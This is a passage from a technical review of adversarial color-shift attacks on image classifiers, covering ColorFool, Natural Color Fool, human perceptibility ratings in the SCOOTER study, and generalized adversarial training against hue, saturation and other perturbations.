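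*Back in Black* (Mahmood and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 20 black-box attacks, makes ColorFool look weaker than it is. It lists ColorFool at 41.5% on CIFAR-10 and 22.3% on ImageNet and describes its performance as relatively poor. Mahmood and colleagues compiled published results instead of rerunning the attack, and their two numbers match ColorFool's own figures for transfer from ResNet18 to ResNet50. They conjecture that a version that queries the target could do better, but ColorFool already queries the model it attacks, which is how it reached 97.5% and 91.7%.

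Such comparisons mislead because the success rates were achieved under different conditions. In the survey, Mahmood and colleagues describe each published rate by three conditions: whether the model must give a wrong answer, whether the attacker has a fixed budget of queries, and whether the image must stay within a numerical distance of the original. They classify ColorFool as having to meet only the first. An attack that must also keep the image within a small distance of the original may have a lower success rate and still be more impressive.

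A year later, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-ran ColorFool themselves in *Natural Color Fool*, using ResNet-18 to make the images from a different set of 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures. ResNet-50 misclassified 22.9% of these images. This is close to the original 22.3%, but they counted wrong answers instead of changed ones, and ResNet-50 misclassified 7.5% of the pictures without any attack. By either measure, ColorFool's images seldom fool a better network than the one they were made on.

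### JPEG compression and median filtering

Some defenses clean the image before it reaches the classifier. JPEG compression discards fine detail. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighborhood, which removes isolated specks. Both work well against the fine noise of pixel-norm attacks but should do little against a smooth change of color over a whole region.

ColorFool survived filtering and compression better than most of the pixel-norm attacks, but its success rate still fell substantially. In the filter paper, Shamsabadi and colleagues report that its success rate against ResNet50 on ImageNet fell from 91.7% to between 60.6% and 66.4% after JPEG compression, depending on the quality setting. After median filtering, it was 54.6% with the smallest neighborhood (2 by 2 pixels) and 74.0% with the largest (5 by 5). The original ColorFool paper had reported success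 rates consistently above 60% after filtering for all its color attacks. DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest possible pixel change, fell from 98.3% to between 30.4% and 41.2% under the same median filters.

JPEG compression at its top quality setting is almost invisible, yet it undid about a third of ColorFool's successes. The stopping rule is again the more likely explanation, since such light compression can't have restored the original colors. The search stops at the first success, so an image may have only just crossed into a wrong class, and a tiny disturbance can push it back. Continuing the search would probably help more of the images survive compression, but with larger color changes.

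The success rate after filtering also includes errors that the filter itself causes. Another filter, at its coarsest setting, leaves only two levels per color channel, and it increased ColorFool's measured success to 94.6% because it ruins the picture. The 2-by-2 median filter has a smaller effect. SparseFool, which alters only a few scattered pixels that a median filter easily removes, still had 18.0% success after it. The filter's own errors probably account for no more than about that much, so most of ColorFool's 54.6% comes from the recoloring.

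A defender can also use filters to detect adversarial images, by running the classifier on each image before and after filtering and flagging it if the class probabilities change a lot. Shamsabadi and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of clean images would be flagged. On the private scenes with ResNet50, 75% of ColorFool's images went undetected, compared with 73% for the 2018 attack and 1% for DeepFool. ColorFool's success rate also stayed above 99% on a CIFAR-10 network with pixel-norm adversarial training.

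### What the region rules buy

The rules add almost nothing to success or transfer, so their benefit must be more natural-looking pictures. Shamsabadi and colleagues show sample images in which the version without rules produces unrealistic colors and the full version does not. They also report scores from NIMA, a network that predicts how people would rate the quality of a photograph.

| Average NIMA score, attacks on ResNet50 | Private scenes | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
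|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 5.02 | 4.91 | 5.23 |
| 2018 attack | 5.05 | 5.01 | 4.80 |
| ColorFool | 5.22 | 5.04 | 5.24 |
| ColorFool without region rules | 5.24 | 5.05 | 5.24 |

The NIMA scores do not support the claim about naturalness, because they are practically equal for the two versions of ColorFool throughout. The recolored scenes even score higher than the untouched photographs. NIMA scores seem to rise with something like vividness or general appeal, which a picture can have even with unnatural colors such as a purple lawn, so tests with people are needed to determine whether the images look natural. Yuan and colleagues used two NIMA models in their re-run, one for technical quality and one for aesthetics. ColorFool scored higher than the 2018 attack on aesthetics (4.439 against 4.326) and slightly lower on technical quality (4.918 against 4.924).

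The rules guarantee that skin keeps its color wherever the segmentation network has found the person. If the network misses someone, that person is treated as part of the free regions and may come out blue. If it finds only half of a face, the other half may change color, leaving a visible seam. Shamsabadi and colleagues used a single segmentation network and did not report how often it made such mistakes.

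Yuan and colleagues make a different objection, that ColorFool's designers chose the four protected types by intuition. Many other things have familiar colors, such as lemons, fire engines and brown bears. This matters a great deal for ImageNet, where most of the classes are animals or objects outside the four types. In a picture of a dog on a lawn, ColorFool's rules keep the grass a believable green but allow the dog, which the classifier has to identify, to take any color, including violet.

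### Natural Color Fool

Yuan and colleagues wanted realistic colors for every kind of region, without naming special cases, and images that transfer. Their attack takes its colors from real photographs. For each of the 150 region types in ADE20K, such as cars and mountains, they sorted the labeled examples into 20 clusters with similar colors and picked one example from each cluster. This gave them a library of 3,000 sets of colors.

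To recolor a picture, the attack segments it and draws one of the 20 sets for each type of region it finds. It then blends the sets into one target for the whole picture, weighting each by the area of its region. Finally it applies one formula to every pixel:

x* = T(x − μ) + μH

Here x is the pixel's three Lab numbers, μ is the average color of the picture and μH is the average color of the target. T is a 3-by-3 matrix that stretches and mixes the channels so that the colors of the new picture vary as much as those of the target do. Write Σ for the covariance matrix of the picture, which records how strongly each channel varies and how the channels vary together, and ΣH for that of the target. The condition on T is

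T Σ Tᵀ = ΣH

Many matrices satisfy it. The attack uses the one that moves the colors least overall:

T = Σ^(−1/2) · (Σ^(1/2) · ΣH · Σ^(1/2))^(1/2) · Σ^(−1/2)

With a single channel, T is just the standard deviation of the target divided by that of the picture.

The regions therefore decide only the overall mix of colors, and nothing ties a color to the region it came from. A simple case shows what can go wrong. Suppose a picture is half sea, with b = −30, and half boat, with b = 20. The average is −5 and the standard deviation is 25. The library supplies a greener sea at b = −10 and a blue boat at b = −40, so the target has an average of −25 and a standard deviation of 15. Then T = 15/25 = 0.6, and the formula gives

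sea: 0.6 · (−30 + 5) − 25 = −40

boat: 0.6 · (20 + 5) − 25 = −10

The sea and the boat have swapped colors. Both colors come from real photographs, but each is on the wrong object. However, every pixel goes through the same formula, so a segmentation mistake can't leave a seam.

T also acts on L, so this attack does not hold lightness fixed, as ColorFool tries to.

The attack chooses among recolorings using a substitute model, a network whose parameters the attacker has, and never queries the model under attack. It makes 50 random targets and keeps the one that most favors a wrong class, measured as the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. Then it adjusts the entries of T with 15 gradient steps, moving no entry by more than 0.2. This is much like PGD, but it changes nine numbers instead of thousands of pixels. The attack repeats this procedure ten times and keeps the best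 result, for a total of 500 recolorings and 150 gradient steps per picture.

### How well Natural Color Fool transfers

Yuan and colleagues made the images using ResNet-18, and the table shows the share that each target model misclassified. ViT-S and DeiT-S are vision transformers, a newer design that differs a lot from ResNet-18.

| | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | ViT-S | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
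| No attack | 11.4% | 19.2% | 7.5% | 13.3% | 5.8% |
| 2018 attack | 46.9% | 31.3% | 37.0% | 44.5% | 22.2% |
| ColorFool | 27.8% | 28.1% | 22.9% | 35.5% | 9.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | 72.1% | 48.3% | 66.7% | 53.0% | 32.8% |

The average error over all eight unseen models in this experiment was 57.0% for Natural Color Fool, 37.7% for the 2018 attack and 24.5% for ColorFool, compared with 11.5% with no attack. With other substitute models included, Natural Color Fool averaged 54.5%. Making the images on three networks together raised the error of ResNet-50 to 71.6%.

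The three attacks were about equal on the substitute itself, at 92.9%, 93.4% and 93.0%. But ColorFool and the 2018 attack stop at their first success, while Natural Color Fool keeps searching for the recoloring that the substitute gets most badly wrong. So the comparison doesn't show that colors from real photographs transfer better than arbitrary ones. Testing that would require giving ColorFool the same search.

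Yuan and colleagues did take their own attack apart, with Inception-v3 as the substitute. These are the errors of ResNet-50 on the resulting images:

| Version of the attack | Error of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| No attack | 7.5% |
| One random recoloring from the library | 24.2% |
| Best of 50 random recolorings | 33.0% |
| The same, with gradient steps | 39.7% |
| The full attack, with ten repetitions | 47.7% |

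A single random recoloring, made without any model, tripled the error, about matching the 25.3% reached by ColorFool's images from Inception-v3. The search then doubled this higher error. Training on random recolorings from such a library would therefore give a network many damaging examples with little computation, though seldom the worst ones.

The variety of the library also affects the attack's success. Without a library, the attack had only its gradient steps, and ResNet-50's error was 14.2%. As Yuan and colleagues added region types, success rose quickly, then leveled off after about 30 of the 150. They name the fixed choice of 20 color sets per type as a limitation because it leaves gaps between the sets.

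They also tried three segmentation networks, with ResNet-18 as the substitute. ResNet-50's error was 66.7%, 61.1% and 62.0% with the three networks, and no target's error changed by more than about six points. The attack is not very sensitive to the segmenter, which makes sense because the regions are only inputs to a blend. They measured only the attack's success, not whether a worse segmentation makes the colors less believable.

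### What happens when the defender removes the color

Yuan and colleagues put several filters in front of VGG-19, including JPEG compression and grayscale conversion. They generated all the attack images using Inception-v3.

| Error of VGG-19 | No filter | JPEG | Gray |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 11.4% | 17.4% | 26.7% |
| 2018 attack | 45.8% | 52.7% | 33.6% |
| ColorFool | 31.8% | 42.1% | 31.1% |
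| Natural Color Fool | 57.7% | 62.6% | 37.9% |

They point out that JPEG compression raised their attack's success rate from 57.7% to 62.6%. But it also raised the error on unaltered pictures by 6.0 points, more than the 4.9 points the attack gained. The compression makes VGG-19 less accurate in general rather than making the attack stronger, which fits their explanation that such filters damage features of the object.

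The gray column helps show how much of the damage comes from color and how much from altered light and dark, a question the 2018 attack left open. A gray picture keeps only the light and dark. Without a filter, the 2018 attack added 34.4 points to the error of VGG-19, compared with 6.9 on gray pictures. The corresponding numbers are 20.4 and 4.4 for ColorFool, and 46.3 and 11.2 for Natural Color Fool. Roughly a fifth to a quarter of the added error remains without color, so most of it seems to come from color. In points, the remainder is smallest for ColorFool, which fixes L, and largest for Natural Color Fool, which changes L freely.

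The split is only approximate, because the conversion to gray causes errors of its own, and some of them probably fall on the same pictures that the attacks would have spoiled. As a defense, the conversion also makes a network trained on color pictures much less accurate. VGG-19 made more than twice as many mistakes on unattacked pictures after they were converted to gray, and it gained less than one point against ColorFool.

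## Whether people notice the recolored images

A photograph turned gray looks altered to almost anyone, but people still see the same dog or truck in it. Papers on color attacks often conflate recognizing the object with not noticing the change. Hosseini and Poovendran require that a person recognize the same object after the color shift, but they later write that the change "is not visible" because the picture stays smooth and natural-looking. A purple frog meets their requirement because people can still recognize it as a frog, but the color looks unnatural and the change is visible.

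A color shift may preserve an image's label or go unnoticed, but neither guarantees the other. If people mistake a lemon shifted to green for a lime in an untouched photograph, the change goes unnoticed but the label is wrong. Training against color shifts only requires the shift to preserve the label, because the trainer gives each shifted picture its original label. An attacker who has to get a picture past a human moderator also needs the shift to go unnoticed.

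### A definition with three conditions

Dren Fazlija and colleagues separate the two properties in *SCOOTER*. Their definition starts from a picture x that has exactly one correct class, which the network gets right. A changed picture x′, made without a numerical bound on the pixels, is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

1. People most often give x′ the same label as x.
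2. The network gives x′ a different label from the one people give it.
3. |E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ

R is a person's rating of how real a picture looks, E is the average, and Δ is a tolerance, set at 0.2 on a five-point scale. The third condition compares attacked pictures with the original photographs, so attacked ImageNet pictures can be as grainy and badly lit as the originals and still meet it.

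Fazlija and colleagues tested the second condition by running the network and the third by asking people. They did not test the first, since nobody in their study had to name an object. This matters for their sample picture, which ImageNet labels "green lizard", because one of the attacks covered it in an unrealistic red and people might not call the result a green lizard.

### How the raters judged the pictures

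The raters came from Prolific, an online service for paid studies, and worked on their own computers. They had to read five color-blindness plates without a mistake, then pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Of the 128 people invited to the first experiment, 17 failed the color test, although all had reported normal color vision. Some of them were probably careless, because many never used the answer "I don't see a digit". Seventy-four people completed the experiment.

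Each rater scored 50 unaltered and 50 attacked photographs, in random order, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six more pictures were attention checks, and failing two of them disqualified the rater. Over six experiments, 346 people gave 34,600 ratings.

Raters saw one picture at a time and not necessarily both versions of it, so a red truck that had turned green could pass as a green truck. But they knew they were looking for edits, so they probably noticed more than a casual viewer would. The instructions listed unnatural coloring, such as grayscale, as a modification, and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers.

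An ordinary significance test cannot show that two sets of pictures look equally real, because a failure to find a difference may only mean that there were too few ratings. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which assumes that the average ratings differ by more than 0.2 unless the data rule this out. To choose that margin, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 raters from each of the first three experiments. In the most variable experiment, the average rating for unaltered photographs was 0.921 overall and ranged from 0.748 to 1.114 across groups. The margin reflects this variation between groups of raters, and a gap of 0.2 may or may not matter in practice. Every gap they found was greater than 1, so the choice of margin did not affect the results.

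### The ratings

The first three attacks in the table change colors. They are the 2018 attack, Natural Color Fool, and cAdv, which feeds manipulated color hints to a network that colorizes pictures. The last three use diffusion models, a kind of image generator. Fazlija and colleagues cite ColorFool but did not test it.

| Attack | Success rate | Average rating, attacked | Average rating, unaltered | Gap |
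|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 attack | 14.2% | −1.063 | 0.921 | 1.984 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.674 | 0.919 | 2.593 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.687 | 1.029 | 2.716 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.386 | 1.000 | 2.386 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.519 | 0.587 | 1.106 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.155 | 0.715 | 1.870 |

All six attacks were perceptible. For the 2018 attack, the rating gap was about ten times the margin, and the average attacked picture was rated "probably modified". For cAdv, the gap was about 2.5 times the typical spread of individual ratings, which is very large for a psychological experiment.

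The 2018 attack is the simplest of the six, but people found its pictures less obviously altered than those of the two newer color attacks. Natural Color Fool's pictures looked the most altered, even though their colors come from real photographs, because the attack often tints the whole picture strongly. These results provide little evidence about ColorFool, whose region rules have not yet been tested with people.

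The comparison between attacks is not quite fair, because raters saw only the pictures on which each attack had succeeded. The attacks started from 2,966 photographs that the target network, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against small pixel changes, classified easily. The 2018 attack succeeded on about 420 of them and Natural Color Fool on about 2,700. According to Fazlija and colleagues, the 2018 attack's pictures tended to look grayish, which suggests that many successes needed a large drop in saturation and came late in the search. Against a weaker network, the 2018 attack would more often succeed by changing hue alone, and those pictures could look either more or less natural.

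### GPT-4o and automated quality scores

A human study of one attack costs about $293, so Fazlija and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures, rate the images on the same five-point scale. This cost at most $4.90 per attack at June 2025 prices. GPT-4o rated 95.8% of the unaltered photographs as real. It flagged 89.1% of the 2018 attack's pictures as modified, 90.2% of cAdv's and 94.7% of Natural Color Fool's.

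GPT-4o did much worse on two of the diffusion attacks, flagging 61.4% of ACA's pictures and only 29.5% of AdvPP's. On average, it rated AdvPP's pictures slightly closer to real than to modified, while people leaned toward modified. So a bad rating from GPT-4o was a fairly good sign that people would notice an attack, but people might also notice attacks that it rated well. These results are for a 2024 model, and newer ones may do better.

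Earlier papers mostly relied on automated quality scores, which did worse than GPT-4o. Fazlija and colleagues combined eight such scores into one ranking. Natural Color Fool, the most noticeable attack, ranked first with 31 points. The 2018 attack tied for second with 21, and AdvPP, the least noticeable, ranked second to last with 17.

Part of this reversal may be an artifact of set size. Most of the eight scores compare the whole set of attacked pictures with the whole set of originals. Natural Color Fool's set covered nearly all the originals, while AdvPP's had only about 240 pictures, and a small set will differ from a large one even if every picture in it looks perfect.

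Scores that compare each picture with its original avoid this problem, but they did not match human judgment well either. TOPIQ was the most consistent of the 15 scores that Fazlija and colleagues tried. Its rank correlation with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship, was 0.46 for the 2018 attack, 0.13 for Natural Color Fool and −0.06 for cAdv. NIMA, the score used for ColorFool and Natural Color Fool, was not among the 15.

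### Whether people still name the object correctly

No study seems to have tested whether people can name the objects in pictures made by uniform hue and saturation shifts in HSV. The closest is an experiment on opponent colors by Geirhos and colleagues, who converted pictures to a color space modeled on the signals from the eye. They flipped the sign of both color channels and kept luminance the same, which amounts to half a turn of hue. Six observers saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then a noise pattern, and then chose the picture's category. Geirhos and colleagues class the change as one of the "comparatively minor" distortions in their study.

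The evidence is encouraging, but rotating hue by 180 degrees in HSV also changes which areas look light or dark, which makes the recoloring harsher. The experiment used only one fixed recoloring, and the worst shift for a network may or may not be bad for people.

People can recognize objects even in *negatives*, which reverse both color and brightness, when the shapes are distinctive. In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images* (2017), ten people identified traffic signs with only about 1% lower accuracy on color negatives. But they had sample pictures of the signs to compare with, and traffic signs have simple shapes and bold symbols that stay recognizable in negatives.

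Psychologists call an object color-diagnostic if people strongly associate it with one color. *The use of conceptual components in language production* gives bananas and tennis balls as examples, and cars and butterflies as objects with a weaker link to any one color. According to *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (2020), the psychologists Tanaka and Presnell found that color helps people recognize objects such as fruit but has little effect for man-made objects such as airplanes.

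A wrong color can also hinder recognition more than no color. *Is “sky” bluer than “grass” is green?* reviews earlier experiments and reports that people recognize objects faster and more accurately in their typical colors than in atypical ones, especially objects like bananas. *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions* adds that atypically colored objects tend to attract attention. The same odd color may therefore both slow recognition and reveal the alteration. Slower recognition does not make the label wrong, though, and most of this research concerns speed at least as much as errors.

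Removing all color has little effect on how well people recognize objects if they have time to look. In *Revisiting Snodgrass and Vanderwart in photograph form*, people correctly named 95% of color photographs and 94% of gray ones, a difference chance could easily explain, and took about four seconds per picture either way. These results are better evidence that people can recognize images after large cuts in saturation than after large hue shifts, because a blue banana gives people a misleading clue instead of just removing one.

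Fazlija and colleagues ran the 2018 attack's successful pictures through four other ordinary ImageNet networks, which still classified 93% to 96% of them correctly. The same four networks correctly classified 66% to 92% of Natural Color Fool's pictures. Most of these pictures must still show enough of the object to identify it. People could probably name it too, but networks use different cues from people, and all the originals were easy pictures.

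### How wide the training range should be

Training should include shifts that people notice, as long as they still give the picture its original label. According to the ratings in *SCOOTER*, the pictures that fooled the network were, on average, clearly altered, so training only on unnoticed shifts would leave out most of the shifts it is supposed to protect against.

For many classes, the hue shifts used in training can probably span the whole color wheel. Hosseini and Poovendran used this full range on CIFAR-10, which is reasonable because the dataset consists of four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal, none defined by its color. ImageNet is more difficult because its classes include lemons, green lizards, and dog breeds and bird species that differ partly in color. A medical dataset in which color is part of the diagnosis would need an even narrower range.

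Wrong labels are also a bigger danger in worst-case training than in random augmentation. Suppose a tenth of all hue shifts make a lemon look like a lime. Random augmentation then gives about a tenth of the shifted lemons a wrong label. A worst-case search looks for the shift with the highest loss, and a network that tells lemons from limes well will have a high loss on those same shifts. The search could therefore pick a mislabeled picture almost every time, and the network would learn to ignore a color difference it needs to tell the two fruits apart. Adversarial training may need a narrower range of hue shifts than random augmentation.

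The human evidence supports reducing saturation all the way to gray for most objects, but there is no comparable evidence for increasing it. An added shift of +1, the upper limit in Hosseini and Poovendran's training, brings every pixel to full saturation. Even a white wall then takes on a strong color, and a pale object in front of it may disappear. A modest upper limit would be safer, as would multiplying saturation instead of adding to it.

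A naming experiment could replace these guesses. Researchers would shift the hue of each class's images in steps, ask people what they see, and end the range where the most common answer changes, which is the first condition in Fazlija and colleagues' definition. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) already provides methods for such a test. It reports large experiments of this kind on 17 sets of distorted pictures, with open data and code. It also found that the best networks had by then matched or exceeded human accuracy on such pictures, so the experiment should include current networks rather than assume that people will do better.

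## Training on worst-case hue and saturation shifts together with other perturbations

Generalized adversarial training (GAT), by Hsiung and colleagues, lets the attacker turn the hue to any point on the color wheel but allows only modest changes of saturation. They set these limits without a naming experiment. GAT trains a network on the worst hue and saturation shifts that a gradient search finds, always together with rotation, brightness, contrast and ℓ∞ noise. This mixture makes the network robust to a wide range of attacks, but it is hard to tell what the color shifts contribute.

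### The composite attack

GAT trains on the output of a composite attack, which applies six changes to a picture one after another.

| Change | What it does | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | Adds the same angle to every pixel's hue | −π to π (−180° to 180°) |
| Saturation | Multiplies every pixel's saturation | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | Turns the picture around its center | −10° to 10° |
| Brightness | Adds the same amount to every RGB value | −0.2 to 0.2 |
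| Contrast | Multiplies every RGB value | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| ℓ∞ | Changes each RGB value separately | At most 8/255 (4/255 on ImageNet) |

Hsiung and colleagues call the first five changes "semantic" because they alter the picture noticeably but should not change its meaning. The hue range covers the whole wheel, but the saturation range is narrow. For example, the brownish orange pixel from earlier, with a saturation of 0.75, can only move between 0.525 and 0.975. A picture therefore cannot become nearly gray unless it already was, although people easily recognize most objects in gray photographs.

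For each semantic change, the attack draws a random starting value from the permitted range, then uses PGD to move it in fixed steps in whichever direction raises the loss. Hsiung and colleagues set the step size to 2.5 times the width of the range, divided by twice the number of steps. Their tests use ten steps, so the hue moves 45° at a time. If the search starts at 30° and the loss keeps rising with the angle, the hue goes to 75°, 120° and 165°, then stops at 180°, the end of the range. Steps this coarse can jump over a narrow band of harmful hues, so accuracy under this attack is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

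The published formula clips the new hue to the range from 0 to 2π instead of wrapping it around. Taken literally, this would turn many colors red. *Generalizing Adversarial Training to Composite Semantic Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsiung and colleagues, 2021), an earlier workshop version of the work, does wrap the hue, so the later formula is probably a notation error.

The attack makes one change at a time, starting each from the picture the last one produced, and in tests it stops as soon as the network gives a wrong answer. It therefore sets the hue without taking into account any rotation or contrast change that follows. Adjusting all the values at once was less effective. With the five semantic changes in a learned order, the one-at-a-time search fooled an ordinary ResNet50 on 53.6% of the CIFAR-10 pictures it had classified correctly, while the joint search fooled it on 30.9%. Hsiung and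 colleagues think the larger number of variables makes the joint search harder.

### Choosing the order of the changes

Six changes can be applied in 720 different orders, and the order can affect the picture. For a pixel value of 0.4, adding 0.2 for brightness and then multiplying by 1.3 for contrast gives 0.78, while the reverse order gives 0.72. The order of hue and saturation shifts doesn't matter relative to each other, because HSV stores hue and saturation as separate numbers.

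The order of the attacks matters more with ℓ∞ noise, because noise computed for one coloring of a picture may no longer work after the picture is recolored. On ImageNet, hue followed by ℓ∞ noise fooled an ℓ∞-trained network on 72.3% of the pictures it had classified correctly, while noise followed by hue fooled it on 64.6%. For GAT, the rates were almost equal, at 60.9% and 60.8%.

The attack can use a random order or learn one. To learn an order, it first writes it as a square table with a row for each turn and a column for each change. A 1 marks the change that happens at that turn, and everything else is 0. Gradient steps cannot work on a table of zeros and ones, so the attack relaxes it to a table of fractions in which every row and every column sums to 1. One round of learning goes like this:

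1. At each turn, blend the pictures that the different changes would produce, using the fractions in that row as weights. Compute the loss of the final picture and its gradient with respect to every fraction.
2. Multiply each fraction by e raised to the power of its gradient, which enlarges the fractions that raise the loss.
3. Rescale the rows and the columns in turn, 20 times, so that they all sum to 1 again (or very nearly).
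4. Give each turn the change with the largest fraction in its row. If two turns pick the same change, use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for one-to-one assignments, to settle the conflict.

Suppose the attack uses only hue and rotation, all four fractions are 0.5, and the gradient is 0.4 for hue in the first turn and 0 for the rest. The second step raises the fraction for hue in the first turn to 0.5 · e^0.4 ≈ 0.75. Rescaling then makes the first row 0.55 for hue and 0.45 for rotation, and the second row 0.45 for hue and 0.55 for rotation, so the attack applies hue first.

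Compared with random orders, learned orders raised the success rate by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet. Some of this gain may come from having more tries rather than from better orders. The learned version revises its order up to five times and stops at the first success, and Tsai and colleagues describe repeated rounds only for that version.

### How GAT trains a network

GAT uses the composite attack as the inner maximization in adversarial training. For each batch of images, it picks one order for the six changes, applies each change with seven search steps, and then adjusts the network to classify the results correctly. The attack does not stop early during training, so every image gets all six changes. This takes 42 search steps per batch, compared with seven in the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues.

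Hsiung and colleagues report two versions, GAT-f with random orders and GAT-fs with learned ones. Training a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 with eight V100 graphics processors took about 16 hours for GAT-f and about 28 hours for GAT-fs. On ImageNet they trained only GAT-f, which took about three days on 64 graphics processors.

The "f" stands for fine-tuning. All the reported models started from networks already adversarially trained against ℓ∞ noise, because Hsiung and colleagues found training from scratch unstable. So a GAT network, unlike an ordinary one, has been trained on ℓ∞ attacks both before and during GAT. A difference between the two could come from the color shifts, the other semantic changes or the ℓ∞ training.

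In the workshop version, Tsai and colleagues used the larger WideResNet34 design to train one network from scratch and fine-tune another that already had ℓ∞ training. Under a hue attack, the network trained from scratch classified 80.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and the fine-tuned one 83.2%. Under all five semantic changes, the figures were 60.8% and 64.0%. Most of the resistance to hue attacks therefore does not depend on the earlier ℓ∞ training, although ℓ∞ noise was still one of the six changes used to train the network from scratch.

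### Hue or saturation alone

The hue attack leaves GAT-f and the ordinary ResNet50 with almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, as it does on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network loses 14.4% of its correct answers and GAT-f loses only 1.6%, but GAT-f has fewer correct answers without the attack.

| Pictures and network | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, hue attack | GAT-f, clean | GAT-f, hue attack |
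|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 95.2% | 81.8% | 82.3% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet34 | 94.0% | 75.8% | 83.4% | 82.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 76.1% | 50.9% | 60.0% | 51.0% |
| SVHN, WideResNet34 | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.4% | 92.5% |

(SVHN is a collection of house numbers photographed from the street.)

For ResNet50, GAT has no advantage over ordinary training if hue shifts are the only concern. The GAT network is no more accurate under the hue attack, and on unaltered pictures it is 13 points less accurate for CIFAR-10 and 16 points less accurate for ImageNet. The ordinary WideResNet34 is more sensitive to hue, and GAT-f is 6.5 points more accurate than it under the attack. In these results, GAT raised robust accuracy under hue shifts only where the ordinary network was weak against them.

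On ImageNet, hue shifts still cause GAT-f to misclassify 17.7% of the images it otherwise gets right, even though it was trained on the full range of hues. One likely reason is that some ImageNet classes, unlike those of CIFAR-10, are distinguished partly by color, so a network completely insensitive to hue would make more mistakes on unaltered images.

GAT has almost no room to improve robustness to saturation shifts. Under the saturation attack, the ordinary ResNet50 falls only from 95.2% to 94.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.1% to 72.5% on ImageNet, while GAT-f scores 80.8% and 58.1%. The drops are small because the attack's saturation range is narrow, from 0.7 to 1.3, so they give little evidence of how either network would handle nearly gray pictures.

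The color changes probably account for only a small part of GAT's lower clean accuracy. The ℓ∞-trained ResNet50 that Hsiung and colleagues used for comparison had a clean accuracy of 87.0% on CIFAR-10 and 62.4% on ImageNet, so it already had most of the drop from the ordinary network. GAT-f is another 4.7 and 2.4 points lower, and that further drop includes the effect of all five semantic changes. If the search often produced mislabeled pictures, the small further drop on ImageNet shows that they did not reduce average accuracy much, though they could still have reduced it considerably for a few classes that depend on color.

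### All five semantic changes together

GAT's advantage appears when the attacker combines the changes. When the attacker applied all five semantic changes in a learned order, GAT-f classified 66.0% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 44.2% for the ordinary ResNet50. The gap was larger for WideResNet34, with 67.8% for GAT-f and 29.9% for the ordinary model.

Combining the changes hurts the ordinary network more than its results under single changes suggest. Applied separately, the five attacks made the ordinary ResNet50 misclassify 14.4%, 1.4%, 8.0%, 3.3% and 1.6% of the pictures it had classified correctly. If these failures were independent, about 26% of those pictures would fail under at least one attack. The composite attack made 53.6% fail. The changes must therefore add up, with a hue shift moving a picture closer to a wrong class and a rotation pushing it over. The same calculation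 for GAT-f gives 14%, and the actual loss was 19.8%, so the changes reinforce one another less.

Hsiung and colleagues also built up the attack one change at a time on ImageNet, which shows where the advantage comes in.

| Changes in the attack | Ordinary ResNet50 | GAT-f |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 50.9% | 51.0% |
| Hue and saturation | 45.8% | 48.2% |
| The same, plus rotation | 33.4% | 44.5% |
| The same, plus brightness | 25.8% | 42.2% |
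| The same, plus contrast | 21.1% | 38.9% |
| The same, plus ℓ∞ | 0.0% | 11.8% |

The second row comes closest in these experiments to testing a uniform color shift. GAT-f leads there by 2.4 points, about as much as the ±2.5-point spread that Hsiung and colleagues report for its result under hue alone. The lead grows to 11.1 points when rotation is added and to 17.8 points with all five perturbations, so most of the benefit appears only against attacks that do more than change color. The color training may still help against those attacks, because they all include hue and saturation, and a network without it might have done much worse in the lower rows. Checking this would require a network trained on the other perturbations but not on hue and saturation.

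### The cost in ℓ∞ robustness

Adding the semantic changes to training made the networks easier to fool with ℓ∞ noise. Under AutoAttack, a standard test that combines four attacks, GAT-f had 38.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 49.2% for the ℓ∞-trained ResNet50. On ImageNet, the figures were 20.9% and 28.9%. Training with learned orders narrowed the gap on CIFAR-10, where GAT-fs reached 41.9%.

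GAT-f has an accuracy of 38.7% under the same attack, compared with 0% for an ordinary network. But GAT also trains on the noise, so the difference doesn't show that training on color shifts protects against it. The ℓ∞-trained network, which trained without the semantic changes, had higher ℓ∞ robustness, which suggests that adding those changes reduces it. However, the experiment added all five at once, and rotation or contrast may have reduced robustness more than hue did.

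The ranking reverses when color shifts and noise are combined. Under hue, saturation and ℓ∞ noise, GAT-f kept 39.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the ℓ∞-trained network kept 30.8%. Under all six changes, GAT-f kept 18.8%, which is still low for a classifier with only ten classes, and the ℓ∞-trained network kept 3.7%. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on which attacks one expects.

### Random changes in place of the search

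To test whether GAT needs its search, Hsiung and colleagues ran an ablation without it. They applied the semantic changes to the CIFAR-10 training images in advance, in random amounts and orders, and then ran regular adversarial training on the altered images. They trained WideResNet34 from scratch, from an ordinary network, or from a network trained with TRADES, a variant of ℓ∞ adversarial training.

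| WideResNet34 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Five semantic changes | All six changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.0% | 29.9% | 0.0% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 8.1% | 1.5% |
| Random changes, starting from the ordinary network | 88.1% | 28.5% | 3.9% |
| Random changes, starting from the TRADES network | 85.4% | 47.5% | 9.8% |
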